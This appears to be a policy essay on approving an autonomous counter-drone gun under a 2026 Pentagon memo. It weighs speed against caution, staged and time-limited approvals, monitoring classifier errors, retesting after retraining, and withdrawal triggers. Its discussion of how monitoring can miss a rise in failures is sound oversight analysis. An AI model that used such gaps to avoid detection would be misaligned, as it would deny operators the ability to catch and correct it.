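The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, but also for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a June letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked whether 90 days was enough to analyse how a new policy might endanger American troops. He also warned that if an autonomous weapon hurt allied citizens, the ally might restrict American bases or flights over its territory. A count of casualties would miss that danger, which gives an enemy a reason to trick a hastily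 fielded weapon into causing such an accident. Gallego requested answers by 26 June, including on how the new directive would prevent friendly fire.

### The counter-drone memo

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to get counter-drone systems to troops faster. Its main rules, as ExecutiveGov summarises them, would all affect a gun like the one at the air base:

- Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.
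- The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Lawyers should complete a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- Officials should grant interim, conditional or time-limited approval when tests point to a low or manageable risk.
- Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the joint task force on small drones. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must tell Hegseth's office.

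A corrected version dated 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", Vincent reports. It also changes which lawyer passes completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel.

The memo does not change the rules on operational use or authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety, according to the department's announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. ExecutiveGov reports that the memo also treats delivering a system as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely.

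Several of these rules are compatible with a good safety case. The 10 days for legal review begin only when the lawyers have what they need, so a team that has already prepared separate error rates for air ambulances and airliners can get a careful answer quickly. Reviewing a gun a second time when neither the gun nor its conditions have changed would mostly waste time.

The ban on repeat reviews becomes risky if officials interpret "the same use" loosely. Suppose a desert base has approved the gun, and the base near the civil airfield wants to rely on that approval. Both would use an identical gun to defend a base, but the desert base encounters one crewed aircraft a year, while the other encounters 730. Officials should treat that difference in traffic as a material change. The second base can reuse the test results for the shells and the stop button, but it needs a new argument about aircraft.

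The rule on explanations also gives an official who doubts the gun an incentive to approve it. A refusal needs a signed reason and goes to a higher office, but the published summaries don't mention a duty to explain an approval. The Pentagon could correct this by requiring a signed reason for either decision, and a short safety case would provide one.

### Who is left to check

The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, has to keep up with this faster pace after its authorised civilian posts were cut from 126 to 30. Directive 3000.09 still requires it to evaluate whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have passed realistic tests, approve the test plans for the largest programmes, and set standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding.

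The Pentagon could also move some testing closer to the people who want the weapons. On 30 September Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which is meant to create an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project planned to nominate a commander by 7 January. *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (National Law Review) says the project will try a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A Senate committee's bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests, although Congress may not adopt it.

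A command that tests its own weapons can find faults sooner because its testers know how troops will use the weapons. But its commander would also be responsible for getting them into service, a conflict of interest that an independent office exists to avoid. If Congress creates the command, DOT&E should at least keep the right to see all the raw results and repeat some of the trials.

The office that teaches programmes to apply the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI is also short of staff. KJZZ reports that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Of the ten AI projects that congressional auditors surveyed, four had requirements that did not match those principles.

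### Speed against caution

Supporters of faster approval argue that drones are already flying over the bases. A spokesperson for the joint task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

This argument can be strong, as the gun example illustrates with invented numbers. The base faces 50 hostile drones a year, and every 25 that get through kill two people on average, so without any defence four people would die each year. A gun that stops nine of every ten drones would prevent 3.6 of those deaths, so a six-month delay would lead to about two more deaths. Even if the gun wrongly decided to fire at 1 crewed aircraft in 2,400, the worst rate consistent with the trials, it would kill only about 0.6 people a year at 730 encounters.

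But the base can usually choose something between full autonomy and no gun. Suppose the gun stops eight of every ten drones when the operator selects each target. Autonomous fire would then stop only five more drones a year and save 0.4 lives, fewer than the 0.6 deaths it might cause. If the transponder check works as well as the team hopes, the rate of wrongful decisions is 1 in 240,000 and the expected deaths fall to 0.006 a year, so autonomous fire would again save more lives than it takes. The base should therefore field the gun quickly with an operator selecting targets, and hold back autonomous fire until the team knows when crews switch off their transponders. A count of lives also leaves out the shift of risk from the base to people flying past.

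The AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, wants a much broader halt, with a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous testing provides enough assurance. It argues that there is no evidence that military AI meets international human rights law or even basic principles of safety engineering. The companies that make the systems hold the performance details, and commercial and military secrecy keeps others from checking them. Developers also justify risky systems by pointing to abilities the technology may have in a few years.

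This argument assigns the burden of proof correctly. The institute also wants assessors to test specific claims about a specific use, as a safety case does. The argument is most persuasive for systems that help choose human targets, because errors can kill many civilians and no government has published a full safety case for such a system.

A moratorium on all military AI goes too far. It would stop software that schedules truck repairs, where staff can check the output and a mistake does little harm. A ministry may also have evidence it has not published, although it should expect outsiders to doubt evidence it keeps secret. And a halt can itself harm people if it leaves a base without a defence. The institute's principle works better when officials apply it to one use at a time, so that each use stays forbidden until its own claim has support. Under that approach, the gun may not fire autonomously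 until the rule for crossing aircraft has passed its tests.

### Options between yes and no

The risk owner can approve part of what the base asked for. Each restriction should address a specific weakness in the evidence, because a restriction that doesn't will make the gun less useful without making it much safer.

| Restriction | How it could apply to the gun | Weakness it answers |
|---|---|---|
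| Limited area | Autonomous fire only into a narrow arc that is closed to all aircraft | The trials cannot show a low enough error rate for aircraft |
| Limited targets | No autonomous fire at drone types that the team has not tested | Test results may not hold for a new design |
| Limited conditions | No autonomous fire under jamming | No range could reproduce the expected jamming |
| More supervision | The operator selects every target when the tower link is down | The trials assumed a working link |
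| Staged release | One base uses the gun before the other nine receive it | Faults may appear only in service |
| Expiry date | Approval for autonomous fire ends after six months | The enemy introduces a new drone about every six weeks |

More supervision is the easiest restriction to write down and to overrate. Operators stopped only 12 of 40 planted mistakes, so an extra person watching the same screen for the same four seconds would add little.

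A staged release needs a written test for moving to the next stage. The gun could begin by observing without firing, then fire only at targets that the operator selects, then fire autonomously into the closed arc. It would fire into the wider arc only after the rule for crossing aircraft had passed its tests and the tower had shown that it could hold departures during alerts. A test that required only three months without an accident would prove very little.

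An expiry date protects against the habit of renewing temporary approvals without reviewing them. The enemy would introduce about four new types of drone in six months, so by then the original trials would have tested the gun against an older threat. The gun's software could enforce the date by returning to operator selection when the approval runs out. It should warn the base a month ahead and never switch during an attack. The risk owner should also decide in advance what evidence a renewal needs, because a commander who has relied on autonomous fire for six months will find it hard to give up.

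The counter-drone memo encourages conditional and time-limited approvals like these, but allows them only when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable. Nobody has tested the gun against the expected jamming, so there is no basis for an interim approval to use it in those conditions.

### Watching for a rise in failures

JSP 936 requires teams to monitor the system's performance and its surroundings at an appropriate rate. The rate matters because a serious fault can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose a scratched lens raises the classifier's error rate for crewed aircraft to 1 in 100. The base would have a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure in 100 encounters. By the zero-failure rule, it would need about 300 encounters to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

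This takes five months at 730 encounters a year. The narrower approval allows the gun only 12 encounters a year in autonomous mode, so it would take 25 years. The restriction protects aircraft, but it also removes nearly all the evidence that something has gone wrong.

The team can solve this by letting the classifier label every aircraft that uses the base while a lock keeps the gun from firing. At 40 movements a day, the team would collect 300 in about a week. Software can compare each label with the tower's list of aircraft and send any disagreement to a person. Detecting a rise to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 movements, or 75 days. The team should keep a separate count for each combination of aircraft type and lighting, because results for airliners at noon don't show how well the classifier labels helicopters at dusk.

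One mistake in a week of 300 movements would not prove that the error rate had reached 1 in 100, because a classifier that errs once in 2,400 movements would make at least one mistake in such a week about 12 per cent of the time. It would make two or more mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time, so two mistakes would be strong evidence that the rate had changed.

Missed drones are easier to monitor because they are more common. If the gun still stops nine in ten drones, it has about a 7 per cent chance of missing three or more of the next ten, but if it has fallen to seven in ten, that chance is about 62 per cent. This base is attacked about once a week, so the team would have a fair chance of noticing such a drop within a season.

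### Retesting after an update

When a team updates an AI system, the Ministry of Defence requires it to test old behaviour as well as new. Retraining can cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses one ability while gaining another. Version 3.3 of the gun's classifier might recognise the enemy's latest drone but start to confuse it with a helicopter flying head-on. The ministry also requires a new demonstration after substantial changes to the computer or operating system. The American directive calls for tests of any change made after the initial operational tests, and for monitoring to detect when changes in the surroundings make further tests necessary.

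Full trials of every version would take too long, but the team can recover some of the evidence quickly. It has recordings of the 7,200 aircraft movements from the silent trial. Version 3.3 takes a tenth of a second to label each movement, so it can label them all in 12 minutes. If it makes no mistakes, the recordings support the same error rate for it as for version 3.2, provided the developers never trained it on the recordings or used earlier results to tune it.

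Several bases can also gather fresh evidence quickly by pooling their data. Version 3.3 could run silently beside version 3.2 at ten bases, with only the older version connected to the gun. Together the bases would record 400 movements a day and reach 7,200 in 18 days. An approval that used to take ten weeks could then be finished before the next new type of enemy drone appears. The silent run would include few hostile drones, so the team would still have to fly copies of the new type on a range.

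A retrained classifier should count as a material change under the counter-drone memo, even though the gun looks the same. The new safety review can be short if it covers only what the change could affect. Each base should also keep version 3.2 ready to reinstall. For an AI agent whose memory changes its behaviour without an update, the approval should require retesting at fixed intervals, because there will be no new version to trigger a retest.

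### When to withdraw the system

The Ministry of Defence requires the people responsible for an AI system to stop using it safely if it causes severe harm or is about to. A system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must stay out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. These rules are sound but leave room for argument during a war, so the gun's team should agree on specific triggers before fielding.

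| Trigger | Immediate action | Before autonomous fire resumes |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier calls one crewed aircraft a drone | The operator selects every target at that base | The team explains the mistake, and the risk owner agrees to resume |
| Two such mistakes within 300 movements, or the same mistake at two bases | All ten bases switch to operator selection | The team corrects the fault and repeats the trials |
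| The gun stays in autonomous mode outside its operating conditions | That base switches to operator selection | The team repairs the monitor and tests every mode change |
| The software's digital fingerprint differs from that of the approved version | The gun holds fire and the base uses its other defences | Technicians reinstall the approved version and find out who changed it |
| The gun misses three of ten drones | The gun stays on, and the base adds other defences | Autonomous fire continues while the team looks for the cause |

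The last trigger leaves autonomous fire enabled, because a gun that stops seven drones in ten is still better than no gun. The other triggers concern harm to people the gun should never endanger.

A trigger can also show that the original evidence was insufficient. The trial could rule out only classifier error rates above 1 in 2,400 movements. At that rate, each base would suspend autonomous fire about every two months, compared with about once in ten years at the intended limit of 1 in 146,000. Frequent suspensions would annoy commanders, but raising the threshold for suspension to avoid them would mean accepting an error rate that the risk owner never approved.

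The operator and the base commander should both be able to suspend autonomous fire without asking anyone, but only the risk owner should be able to restore it. In the United States, refusing to restore autonomous fire might count as a denial under the counter-drone memo, so the risk owner would have to sign an explanation and send it to the task force. The recording of an airliner labeled "drone" would be a good explanation.
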